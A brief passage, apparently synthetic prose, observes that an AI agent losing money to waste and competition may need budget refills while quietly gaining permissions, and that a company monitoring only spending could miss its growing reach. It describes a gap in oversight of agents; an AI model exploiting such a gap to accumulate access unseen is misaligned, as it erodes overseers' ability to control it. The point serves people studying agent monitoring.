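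If waste and competition drain an agent's money while nobody reviews its access, the agent could need regular budget refills even as it gains more permissions. A company that monitored only spending would see the agent losing resources and could miss how much more it was able to do.
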